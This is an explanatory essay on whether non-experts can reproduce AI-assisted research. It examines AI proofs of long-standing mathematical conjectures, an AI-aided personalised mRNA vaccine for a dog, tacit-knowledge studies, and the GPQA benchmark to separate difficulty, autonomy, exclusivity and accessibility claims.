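# Can non-experts reproduce AI-driven research, and what does that say about automated science?

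## What does it mean for a non-expert to reproduce an AI result?

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, got a proof of a 60-year-old conjecture by sending ChatGPT a single prompt, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*.

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text and then writes text in answer to a request, called a prompt. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (Boldt, 2026) reports that such models became much better at settling open mathematical questions late in 2025, and companies and researchers have since made similar reports about computer security and biology. If people without training can get such results from a product anyone can buy, then much specialist knowledge has become easy to get, which matters for science and for anyone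 worried about misuse. But Price's case is more complicated. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had tried to prove the same conjecture and got stuck, judged the model's text so poor that an expert had to work out what it meant. Whether a non-expert did an expert's work here, or started something that experts finished, depends on which part of the work one is asking about, and the usual terms for it are imprecise.

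### The vocabulary

A non-expert, or novice, is a person without training in the field of the task, whatever their skill in other fields. Price qualifies because he had no formal training in mathematics and had not yet attended university, according to Nature. A virologist trying to break into a computer network would also be a non-expert. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes* describes an expert, a University of Pennsylvania statistics professor who used GPT-5.6 on a central open question in statistics.

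The definition is awkward because a novice in mathematics can still be skilled at using AI models. Price had been giving ChatGPT open problems for months, and someone who does that knows things about handling a model that a beginner doesn't. This skill, called elicitation, is getting a model to do the best work it can through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or extra software.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with their usual resources, such as web search. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a biology laboratory with either language models or only the internet. The difference in performance between the two groups is the uplift. A novice who succeeds with a model shows no uplift if they would have done as well with a search engine. Laboratories are also where tacit knowledge,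 the know-how people gain through practice and can't fully get from written instructions, matters most. An example is recognising from the look of a cell culture that something has gone wrong.

A general-purpose model is built for many tasks, not for one scientific field. It is public if anyone can use it, free or for a fee, at the time of the test, and internal if only its developer or a few chosen partners can. The date matters because models move between these groups. For example, the AI company Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public, but it is a version of a system that the company had earlier described as too capable to release, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. An open-weight model is a public model that anyone can run on their own machines by downloading its parameters, the numbers it learned in training.

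The model usually runs inside a harness (or scaffold), which is code that prompts it repeatedly, gives it tools and checks its output. An ordinary chat window has almost no harness, while an elaborate harness may run dozens of copies of the model in parallel.

Two more terms help in judging a success. Contamination means that a problem's solution, or most of it, was in the model's training data or is available for the model to look up. The denominator is the total number of problems or attempts, including those that failed. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 for each problem. The systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a formally written proof. The paper reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems out of 68. Announcements of single successes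 seldom give a denominator.

### Four claims in one announcement

When a company or newspaper announces that AI has done something remarkable, readers tend to conclude four things: the task is hard for specialists, the machine did it without human help, only this system can do it, and anyone can now do it. Each claim needs its own evidence. Recent cases in mathematics show that some can be true while others are false.

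The Jacobian conjecture, posed by Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches or squeezes the space around each point. Keller conjectured that if this is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes the first. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a Harvard fellow with an Anthropic affiliation, posted a counterexample found with Fable 5. Nobody doubts that the task was hard for specialists. But Fable 5 was not the only system that could do it, since The Next Web quotes an OpenAI researcher, Aaron Lou, as saying that an internal version of the company's Codex model had found essentially the same counterexample. The claim that the system worked "without human help" also looks doubtful, because the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki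 cautioned that this had been no one-line prompt. Anyone trying to reproduce the result could buy access to Fable 5, but Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* noted that the details of Alpöge's prompting were not public.

Erdős's unit distance conjecture sets a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed it until an OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, nine mathematicians who checked the argument and wrote a shorter version, attribute it to an internal model. The problem was hard, and the public could not use the model that solved it. Outsiders also cannot check whether the model worked alone because, as Boldt complains, OpenAI did not reveal the exact model version, the prompt or any harness. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians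 Aren’t Impressed* likewise reported that, after AI companies announced their results on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the computing power used, the human involvement or whether anyone could reproduce the results. *QED*, which describes an open-source system for writing proofs, found in 2026 that most high-profile demonstrations still relied on closed systems, unreleased models or human-directed workflows.

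The proof of the cycle double cover conjecture shows how hard it can be to define "without human help". The conjecture is that in any network without a bridge (a link whose removal disconnects part of the network), one can choose closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved it in July 2026, and the company published the prompt, about two pages long, as *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*. In it, OpenAI told the model to assume that a proof exists, to use up to 64 agents at once, to avoid telling most of them which approach is currently favoured, and to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. It also listed mistakes to look for, including loops that turn out to repeat a link and arguments that implicitly assume the conjecture.

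Boldt has no doubt that experts who knew the conjecture's pitfalls wrote the prompt. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American, in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, that most of the prompt is there to get the model to put in the effort. Both can be right. Anyone could have written "spend at least 8 hours", but few novices would have come up with the list of graph theory mistakes. Telling the model to assume a proof exists is also a bigger hint than it looks, because it directs the model to prove the conjecture rather than disprove it. The same instruction would have misled the model on the unit distance conjecture, which most experts believed but which is false.

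Here the human help is in the prompt, which is public, so anyone may now be able to get the proof by pasting the two-page prompt into a public model. The model still did not produce the proof unaided. People who treat "autonomous" and "accessible" as the same finding will misread a case like this.

A problem's age is weaker evidence than it seems that the problem is hard even for specialists. Sutherland points out that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which keeps the reputation going. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said of Price's problem that the people who looked at it had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one" (quoted in Scientific American). Sixty years without a proof is good evidence that specialists did not find one, but weaker evidence of how much skill the proof takes.

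### Four kinds of reproduction

Scientists disagree about what to call repeating someone else's result. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "reproducibility" for work with the original data and code and uses "replicability" for work with new data and similar methods. The ACM, the main professional society for computing, once defined the two terms the other way round but later swapped them, as *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains. It is safer to describe what someone actually did, and with AI results people do four different things.

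A non-expert can rerun the same prompt on the same model. This requires the prompt, the model version and the harness, and it takes patience because a model's output varies from run to run. Boldt compares the situation to chemistry, where researchers describe their set-up as fully as they can and accept that an element of chance remains. If a prompt works with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, then *n* runs all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a prompt that works one time in ten, ten runs will all fail about 35% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to push that below 5%. One failed rerun is therefore very weak evidence against the original result. The original result can also look more reliable than it is, if someone made 29 runs and reported only the one that worked.

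Reproducing a result with a different model tests whether only the original system can produce it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Price and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem from a list of open ones maintained by Epoch, a research group. Epoch then ran the problem in its own harness, where Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on a high setting all solved it at least some of the time. This is strong evidence that the ability isn't exclusive to one company's models, but it doesn't show whether novices could get the same result, because the people who ran the tests do so professionally.

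Of the four kinds of reproduction, getting the result with a less skilled user is the one relevant to novices, and the least common. In the National Academies' terms, it tests a third concept, "generalizability", which is whether a finding holds for a different population. The results are also hard to interpret. According to METR's account of the laboratory study, a trial with human users simultaneously measures the model's best ability and the participants' ability to use it. When novices fail, the model may have been too weak, or they may have prompted a capable model badly.

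People can also check a finished result, which is often far easier than finding it. The Jacobian counterexample is an extreme case. Its third coordinate is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*. At (1, −3/2, 13/2) this is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, at (−1, 3/2, 13/2) it is −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0, and at (0, 0, −1/4) every term is 0. The other two coordinates also agree at these points, so the map sends three different points to the same place and has no inverse. A patient teenager can check this by hand, and a computer algebra program can quickly confirm that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Finding the map is much harder. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that more than a thousand equations have to hold at once, far more than there are free coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it.

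Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map in the proof assistant Isabelle, and others released Lean versions on the day of the announcement. None of them reproduced the discovery or claimed to, but someone who reads that "independent teams confirmed the result within hours" could easily think they had.

Most results are not so easy to check. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which reports model-generated proofs in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis, says that verification takes someone who understands the definitions, the cited results and the local literature. Proof assistants can do only part of that work. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a checked proof establishes the formal statement, but novelty, significance and the human contribution need separate evidence.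 In a blog post on Price's problem, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), Tao similarly distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it into something other mathematicians can use. AI tools made the first two steps very fast for that problem, but the third still took experts. A novice may therefore reproduce only one stage of a piece of research.

### What changed between the original and the copy

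Five things can differ between an original result and its reproduction: the user, the model, the harness, the hints, and the money and number of attempts. The table lists them for an invented case in which a professor gets a public model to prove an open conjecture and publishes the proof. A month later, a nurse gets the same model to prove it too, and the headline is that no expertise was needed.

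| What can vary | Original | "Replication" |
|---|---|---|
| User | Professor of graph theory | Nurse with no training in mathematics |
| Model | Public model A | Public model A |
| Harness | Ordinary chat window | Ordinary chat window |
| Hints | Statement of the problem only | Statement, plus one sentence naming the trick in the published proof |
| Money and attempts | 20 runs at $10 each | 20 runs at $10 each |

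Suppose a professor without a hint and a nurse with one each get a correct proof in 4 runs out of 20. This doesn't show whether the professor's training made a difference, because both the user and the hint changed. Training may matter a great deal, with the hint making up for the nurse's lack of it, or neither may matter because the model can find the proof without them. The result shows only that a novice who has been told the trick can sometimes get the proof. If the nurse were tested without the hint and got 0 out of 20, that would cast doubt on the claim that non-experts can reproduce the result without expert help.

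How much a result tells us also depends on whether the change made success more or less likely. Replacing the professor with the nurse should, if anything, make success less likely, so a success after that change alone would be impressive. Adding a hint makes success more likely, so a success after it means less. The reverse is true of failures, so a novice's failure is more informative if they had a hint.

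After the Jacobian announcement, a forum user, SonOfLilit, used hints of this sort in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*. SonOfLilit gave one copy of Fable the answer and asked it to write a route to the counterexample without spoilers. A second copy then tried to follow the route, and SonOfLilit removed details when this was too easy and added hints when it was too hard. SonOfLilit wanted to understand how someone might think of the map, and the exercise is sensible for that purpose. It would be worthless as a test of whether the public can find such results, because the known answer shaped the route from the start.

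A model can also get a hint from web search, without anybody typing one. In the cycle double cover prompt, OpenAI allowed the model to search the web for ordinary background and standard theorems but forbade it to look for a solution to the conjecture. There was no published proof to find in July 2026, but there is one on the web now, so if someone repeats the run with the search tool on, the model could find it.

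## When is a specialised task already documented?

Specialists publish procedures for their work, such as how to find a tumour's mutations or make a vaccine. If manuals and free software cover every step of a specialist's job, an outsider who completes it with a chatbot has followed instructions, which is a smaller achievement than a discovery. The best-known recent case is that of Rosie, a dog in Sydney with mast cell cancer, the most common skin cancer in dogs. Her owner, Paul Conyngham, used ChatGPT and other AI tools to help design a vaccine against the dog's tumours, and Rosie had her first injection in December 2025.

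### How Rosie got her vaccine

A personalised cancer vaccine treats a patient who already has cancer. Mutations in a tumour change some of the proteins its cells make, and biologists call an altered fragment that the immune system can recognise a neoantigen. The vaccine contains mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making copies of these fragments. The body makes the copies and trains its T cells to kill any cell that displays them. Each patient needs a new design because tumours differ.

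The health magazine POZ (2026) pointed out that researchers had worked on such vaccines for at least a decade before Rosie's. *The Rosie Protocol* (Conyngham, 2026), a magazine adaptation of a long account on X, names the people and tools behind each step. The table follows that account, with some details from the scientists involved.

| Step | Published procedure | Who did it | Needs besides text |
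|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing tumour and healthy DNA | Yes, a routine paid service | The Garvan Institute and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) | Tissue from a vet, a laboratory, sequencing machines |
| Finding mutations | Yes, free standard software | Conyngham, with chatbots | Computing power, much debugging |
| Choosing targets | Yes, though thinner for dogs than for humans | Conyngham, with chatbots | The same, plus judgement about the predictions |
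| Designing the mRNA | In part: known components, no single recipe | Conyngham, with Gemini and Grok, by Conyngham's account | Advice from a UNSW scientist |
| Manufacture | Yes, detailed laboratory protocols | Pall Thordarson's team at UNSW | An equipped laboratory and practised staff |
| Injection | Yes, under an existing trial approval | Rachel Allavena at the University of Queensland | A vet, ethics approval, two other drugs |

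The sequencing was ordinary work for a genomics laboratory, but the customer was unusual. Ma (2026) reports in *An Australian tech entrepreneur used AI to help create the first-ever bespoke* that ChatGPT suggested immunotherapy and directed Conyngham to UNSW's Ramaciotti Centre for Genomics. Martin Smith, the centre's director, remembered the request as "weird", according to a passage from The Australian reproduced on the link blog skybrian. Smith hesitated over the computing involved, Roberts reports in *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer*, but Conyngham could tell him, as few dog owners could, that analysing the data would be no problem.

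The sequencing produced about 300 gigabytes of data. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, lists the programs that Conyngham ran on it. BWA-MEM lines up the DNA fragments against a reference genome, Mutect2 picks out the mutations, and Ensembl VEP predicts what each one does to a protein. pVACseq then uses a neural network called NetMHCpan to predict which altered protein fragments will stick to the molecules that display them to T cells. Conyngham described these as the same class of tools used in human cancer medicine. The chatbots helped to choose the programs, connect them and fix them when they failed. They failed often because file formats clashed and the dog genome is much less well annotated than the human one.

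Some of the headlines about Rosie mention AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but in *The Rosie Protocol* it belongs mainly to an earlier plan. Conyngham used it to model c-KIT, a mutated protein that drives this cancer, then spent two weeks of computing time testing over a million existing compounds against the model. One matched, but it was under patent and the owner refused to supply it. Conyngham turned to a vaccine only after that, in August 2025. After a night of discussion with ChatGPT, Conyngham favoured a vaccine made of protein fragments, but Deborah Burnett, a UNSW scientist, suggested mRNA.

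The final design fitted on half a page and encoded seven neoantigens. Conyngham says Gemini laid it out and Grok refined it, but the oncologist Justin Stebbing credits UNSW researchers with the construct in an Information Age article. A published record of the drafts would show which account is right.

Thordarson's team had made hundreds of mRNA molecules, though never a cancer vaccine. In less than two months, they copied the DNA template, made mRNA from it and packed the mRNA into lipid nanoparticles, which are tiny droplets of fat. Written instructions for the work existed. *mRNA Synthesis and Encapsulation in Ionizable Lipid Nanoparticles* (McKenzie, Minnell and colleagues, 2023) gives detailed protocols that use commercially available reagents. AIBN (2025), a bioengineering institute at the University of Queensland, announced another protocol six months before Rosie's injection. Seth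 Cheetham, one of its developers, told NEB, a supplier of laboratory reagents, that until then only specialised facilities had been able to make mRNA.

Getting permission to inject the vaccine took Conyngham 120 hours of paperwork, and UNSW would have needed until mid-2026 to set up its own process for such a trial. Mari Maeda of the Canine Cancer Alliance solved the problem by introducing Conyngham to Allavena, who already had approval to test immunotherapy in dogs.

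The $3,000 cost often given in press reports covered only the sequencing. Egan Peltan, a biotech founder with a doctorate in chemical biology, put the real cost of treatment at $20,000 to $50,000, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Science VP Kevin Weil hype AI-assisted dog cancer* (2026). Conyngham spent $20,000 and a year on it, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *mRNA疫苗太慢，狗主人痛失爱犬！全球首个AI定制狗癌疫苗来了* (2026). Neither figure is a market price, because the scientists donated much of their time. POZ cites an estimate of $100,000 for one human patient.

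### Did the vaccine shrink the tumours?

Several of Rosie's tumours shrank within weeks. The largest, about the size of a tennis ball, lost half its size according to POZ and 75% according to IBTimes UK's *Australian Tech Founder Uses ChatGPT and AlphaFold to Design Dog Cancer Vaccine*. Another did not respond, and a surgeon removed it.

Rosie was receiving two other drugs alongside the vaccine. One blocks c-KIT, and the other is a PD-1 inhibitor, an immunotherapy drug that stops tumours from holding back T cells. Thordarson told Roberts that it is difficult to separate the vaccine's effect from that of the immunotherapy drug. Peltan thinks the PD-1 inhibitor is the most likely explanation. That is reasonable, since the drug has a track record and the vaccine had none, but one dog's case can't prove it. Conyngham has written that chemotherapy and immunotherapy had already failed, which counts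 against Peltan's explanation only if the earlier immunotherapy was the same kind of drug.

Mast cell tumours also behave unpredictably without treatment (PYMNTS, *One Dog's Cancer Vaccine Just Became a Real Company*, 2026). Conyngham never made public the grade of Rosie's tumour, which vets would want to know before judging how surprising her improvement was.

Even if the injection did help, tailoring it to Rosie's mutations may not have mattered. Steven Lin, an oncologist at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, told Roberts that ordinary COVID mRNA vaccines can make tumours more sensitive to this type of immunotherapy, and that non-specific RNA can produce a response in laboratory models. So Rosie might have done as well with an off-the-shelf vaccine. Lin thinks a personalised vaccine might still do better and wants a larger study.

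Unlike Rosie's case, a human trial of a similar vaccine had a comparison group. In October 2026, Merck and Moderna released Phase III results for a personalised mRNA vaccine against melanoma. According to the University of Sydney's *World-first personalised therapeutic cancer vaccine cuts risk of melanoma recurrence* (2026), adding the vaccine to immunotherapy after surgery cut the risk of recurrence or death by 42%. Cara (2026) reports in *These Melanoma Patients Got a Vaccine Made for Their Own Tumors* that 82% of the vaccinated patients were free of cancer after two years. The comparison group had the same immunotherapy without the vaccine, so the difference between the groups measures the vaccine's effect. Peltan had complained in March that the field needed Phase III results like these, not anecdotes. The results make it more believable that a vaccine like Rosie's could work, but they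 don't show whether hers did.

Rosie's cancer came back, and she died before a second vaccine was ready. 新智元 relayed this in August 2026, along with Conyngham's explanation that the team could not make the next vaccine fast enough. The delay may explain her death, but only if the second vaccine would have worked.

### From headline to correction

UNSW put out a news release about the project in June 2025, but hardly anyone noticed. The story spread after 13 March 2026, when The Australian ran an article by Natasha Bita under a headline about a tech boss who used AI and ChatGPT to create a cancer vaccine for a dying dog. Most of that wording is defensible, but retellings lost the details. Ma's headline in Fortune called it the first bespoke cancer vaccine for a dog, but researchers had already tried personalised vaccines against brain cancer in dogs, and two mass-produced cancer vaccines for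 dogs were on the market, as POZ added in an update. PYMNTS made a narrower claim, that Rosie's vaccine is believed to be the first mRNA cancer vaccine for a dog designed entirely by computer.

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's head of science, wrote that Conyngham had created the vaccine protocol with ChatGPT and AlphaFold and called it "a glimpse of the future". Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the story "amazing" and suggested, "This should be a company", in a post with 1.3 million views. The Decoder notes that neither mentioned the lack of evidence that the vaccine had worked. Martin Smith, one of the scientists, was also enthusiastic, asking in Bioplatforms Australia's *AI and genomics combine to create personalised cancer vaccine for dog* why doctors weren't offering this to all humans with cancer. The short answer, in March, was that the large trials had not finished.

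Corrections came quickly, several of them from the people involved. Thordarson wrote on X that a popular thread had missed some nuances and that Rosie might not be cured. Therapeutic Innovation Australia's *The story behind the headlines* (2026) highlighted the researchers at two universities who had helped design and deliver the treatment. Conyngham explained more plainly than most of the press that the chatbots did not collect samples, sequence DNA, make the vaccine or inject it, and that every step had needed scientists. Yet the subtitle of the adaptation containing this explanation describes Conyngham as building the vaccine "from scratch".

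Peltan had called the whole thing "a story in search of venture money". By August Conyngham had founded a company, Gamgee, with $4 million from investors led by Founders Fund. Gamgee has begun a trial with 30 dogs. Conyngham, the main witness, now has a financial interest in one version of events. This doesn't make Peltan right about the medicine, and losing a dog to slow manufacturing is a good reason to start a company that makes vaccines faster.

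### An opened field or a known path?

Thordarson most admires that Conyngham identified the neoantigens with no background in biology, medicine or chemistry. On this reading, AI let an outsider work in a field closed to non-experts. No vet offered Rosie a neoantigen vaccine, and Conyngham learned enough genomics, immunology and Australian regulation to get one made while running a business. Conyngham credits the chatbots with giving one individual "the power of a research institute".

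The other reading is that the chatbots guided a skilled outsider through a process that others had already established. Conyngham had 17 years of experience in machine learning, had trained as an engineer and had been a director of Australia's data science association. Conyngham was a novice in biology, but the steps completed with only the chatbots' help were data analysis. Peltan says that all of it could have been done without ChatGPT.

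The second reading fits the steps better. Nearly all of them had standard tools or protocols, and people with the right equipment did the physical work. Human experts also provided two of the decisive contributions, the choice of mRNA and the introduction to Allavena. Conyngham comes close to agreeing, and told 新智元's readers, in effect, that the achievement was new access rather than new science. But a documented process can still be very hard to follow. Ashley Kalinauskas, who runs a veterinary immunotherapy company, estimated that even a simplified version would take months of focused work. A tool that gets a newcomer through it in a year, alongside other duties, is very valuable.

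We don't know how much ChatGPT added because there was no comparison. We would need a data analyst who tried the same job with only a search engine, and a dog owner with no data skills who tried it with the chatbots. I suspect the analyst would get further. Gamgee's trial can't measure this because the company's own software will design the vaccines, so at best it will show whether those vaccines work.

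### What written instructions leave out

A public procedure can still be of little use to an outsider. Explicit knowledge, unlike tacit knowledge, can be put into words, diagrams or code. The sociologist Harry Collins studied the difference in *The TEA Set* (1974) by interviewing scientists at British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970.

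Collins found that no laboratory managed to build the laser from published articles alone. Each successful group had personal contact with people who had a working laser, and contact with a go-between who had never built one didn't help. One difficulty was that the lead from a capacitor to the upper electrode had to be short, and a circuit diagram doesn't show wire length. Scientists who copied the layout of a working laser got this right without knowing that it mattered.

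One objection is that once somebody knows the wire's length matters, they can tell others in a single sentence. Collins also found that some scientists kept details secret from rivals, which has little to do with the limits of language. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins accepted much of this and separated knowledge that people merely haven't spelled out from knowledge that depends on the body or on living in a society. Documentation can eventually cover the unspoken details, as the Queensland protocol was meant to do for mRNA. So Collins's result is strongest for techniques a year or two old. Language models also have the least information about these techniques, because few people have written about their mistakes.

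In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the bolder argument that nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented if design work stopped for so long that nobody could train a successor. Later builders would have the documents but would still have to rediscover part of the craft. The American weapons designers they interviewed said that calculation alone did not settle whether a design would work, so they relied on judgement that took years to acquire from older colleagues and from tests. As historical support, MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that the Soviet Union and Britain each needed years to build a bomb, although the Soviet Union had spies' reports on the American one and British scientists had worked on it.

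Those years are weak evidence for tacit knowledge, since both countries also had to produce the plutonium. The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s is a more direct reply. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and within three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that nobody built the device, so the experiment shows only that outsiders could design a bomb on paper. The physicists were also skilled outsiders trained in a neighbouring field, much like Conyngham, rather than laymen.

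Conyngham's own share of the work was also the part that consists of text: code, data files and half a page of sequence. When a program fails, it usually prints an error message, and the user can paste it into a chatbot and try again within minutes. Laboratory mistakes can go unnoticed, because a spoiled batch may look just like a good one. *Sadly, You Can't Print Your Own (safe) mRNA Vaccine*, a reply to programmers who wanted to make COVID vaccines at home from the published sequence, stresses that many substances must not be in a vaccine even in minute amounts. Finding out whether a chatbot can talk a beginner through such work requires experiments, such as the trial with 153 novices that METR described.

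### Measuring documentation with GPQA

Researchers can measure how well outsiders answer questions using public text, at least when the answers are short. In *GPQA* (2023), David Rein and colleagues had specialists in biology, physics and chemistry write difficult multiple-choice questions with four options. Other specialists in the same field then tried to answer them, as did skilled non-experts who had or were working towards doctorates in other fields. The non-experts could search the web freely but could not use AI assistants, and they spent over half an hour per question on average.

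On the main set of 448 questions, the experts scored 65%, or 74% excluding clear mistakes that they later recognised. The non-experts scored 34%. Guessing gives 25%, so the gap in knowledge is wider than the gap in scores. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 34% then corresponds to a *k* of 12%, and a score of 65% to a *k* of 53%. GPT-4, the best model that Rein and colleagues tested, scored 39%.

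Those figures are out of date. Companies usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI reported 92.4% for GPT-5.2 a month later. Rein's experts scored about 81% on the same subset, which overstates their accuracy because their correct answers helped to select the questions. The test has little room left to distinguish the stronger models released since.

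The non-experts' 34% shows only that clever people without the background could not find or use the knowledge in about half an hour. It may still have been written down, and the models' later scores suggest that much of it was. A language model has never worked in a laboratory, so if it answers correctly, either the answer was in its training text or the text was enough to work it out. Leaked questions could also raise a score, which is why Rein and colleagues asked people not to post examples online. If much of the knowledge was written down, a model can make it usable for people whom a search engine would not have helped, which is roughly what Conyngham says happened with the genomics software.

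We learn much less about whole tasks from this design. Each question needed an answer that a second expert could confirm on paper, which excludes nearly everything that Collins's laser builders learned by visiting one another. Someone else had also decided what to ask, whereas Conyngham had to work out that a dog's tumour needed sequencing and then find a laboratory willing to do it. No group of non-experts answered the questions with a model's help. People scored 34% and a model scored 92% in separate tests, and neither score measures how well a person would do using the model, since that person may ask it the wrong thing or fail to notice when it is wrong.

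## Can amateurs solve open mathematical problems with a chatbot?

Liam Price gave ChatGPT a question that nobody had answered, unlike the GPQA questions, which had known answers. It is number 1196 on a website where Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects Paul Erdős's problems. Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems before he died in 1996.

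### Primitive sets and the Erdős sum

A primitive set is a set of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The set {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {3, 4, 6} isn't, because 3 divides 6. The prime numbers form an infinite primitive set.

Erdős gave every such set a score, the Erdős sum, which adds up 1/(*a* log *a*) for each number *a* in the set, where log is the natural logarithm. The set {2, 3, 5} scores 0.721 + 0.303 + 0.124, or about 1.15, while {4, 6, 9} scores only about 0.32. Large numbers contribute little, but a set can contain infinitely many of them. The set of all primes scores about 1.64, and Erdős conjectured that no primitive set scores higher. Jared Duker Lichtman proved this in 2022, and told Quanta Magazine (2022) that the problem had been a "constant companion" for four years.

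In 1966, Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi posed Problem 1196, which concerns primitive sets whose numbers are all at least *x*. They asked whether the highest possible score falls to 1 as *x* grows. The limit can't be lower than 1, because the numbers with exactly *k* prime factors form a primitive set whose score approaches 1 as *k* grows. A 1935 argument by Erdős gave an upper bound of about 1.78, and Lichtman had since lowered it to 1.399.

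### The prompt

Price knew none of this history when he gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro on Monday 13 April 2026. A reader copied the prompt into pr337h4m's discussion thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. Price told the model not to search the internet, described the task as a test of its ability to craft "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs", and asked for a full proof or disproof. After the problem statement, he reminded the model that the argument might need creative elements. The model worked for 80 minutes and 17 seconds. It then wrote the result up as a paper in about 30 minutes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

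The prompt contains no mathematics apart from the problem itself. By asking for "proof or disproof", Price also avoided the hint that OpenAI gave in its cycle double cover prompt, where it told the model to assume a proof existed. But he did use elicitation skill, because he deliberately didn't tell the model that the problem was unsolved. He and his friend Kevin Barreto had noticed that an earlier model made little headway if they told it that nobody knew the answer. They learned to prompt it, as Barreto put it in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, by "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is".

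### A random walk through the divisors

The proof depends on chains of divisors, such as 12, 4, 2, 1, in which each number divides the one before. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any chain, because one of any two numbers in a chain divides the other.

Now suppose we build the chain at random. No chain passes through both 4 and 6, so the chances of passing through each add up to at most 1. The same is true for a primitive set of any size. So if some random chain passes through each number *n* with probability 1/(*n* log *n*), the probabilities for a primitive set add up to its Erdős sum, which therefore can't exceed 1.

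The difficulty is finding the right chain. Tao, Lichtman, Price and their five co-authors explain in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* that much of the earlier work had implicitly used a chain in which each step divides by the largest prime factor. Starting from 12, this always gives 12, 4, 2, 1. This process favours numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small, and correcting for that leaves a ceiling of 1.78 instead of 1.

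GPT-5.4 Pro chose the divisor at random, using weights from the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in number theory. The function assigns log *p* to every power of a prime *p*, and zero to every other number. Among the divisors of 12, it gives log 2 to 2, log 3 to 3 and log 2 to 4. These add up to log 12. For any *n*, the weights of the divisors add up to log *n*, so dividing each weight by log *n* turns them into probabilities. From 12, the chain moves to 6 with probability 28%, to 4 with 44% and to 3 with 28%.

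In one version of the proof, the co-authors run this process backwards, starting from 1 and multiplying. The chance of ever landing on *n* is then 1/(*n* log *n*), with a relative error that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. For a primitive set of large numbers, the sum is therefore at most 1 plus a tiny error, as Erdős and his colleagues had conjectured.

### Who did the rest of the work

Price thought the answer looked right and sent it to Barreto, who saw that it mattered and told experts. Barreto, a mathematics student, had already solved one Erdős problem without AI, according to Varsity, a student newspaper. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that Barreto also used software from the company Math, Inc. to get the proof certified in Lean. Lichtman had spent seven years on the problem and learned of the solution from an unexpected email,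 according to BBC Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma*.

Lichtman and Terence Tao then worked out what the model's text meant and shortened the proof. In the comments on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, Tao complained that AI-generated proofs like this one dwell on routine steps and don't stress the original ones. OpenAI's published summary of the model's reasoning didn't help either, because it never mentions the von Mangoldt function.

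Within weeks the eight co-authors had used the same idea to settle several other conjectures. According to their disclosure, GPT-5.4 Pro found the first proof of problem 1196 on its own, and a similar run settled problem 1217. The humans contributed the downward chain and suggested two of the lemmas for a new proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem. They also wrote and reviewed the final version of every proof.

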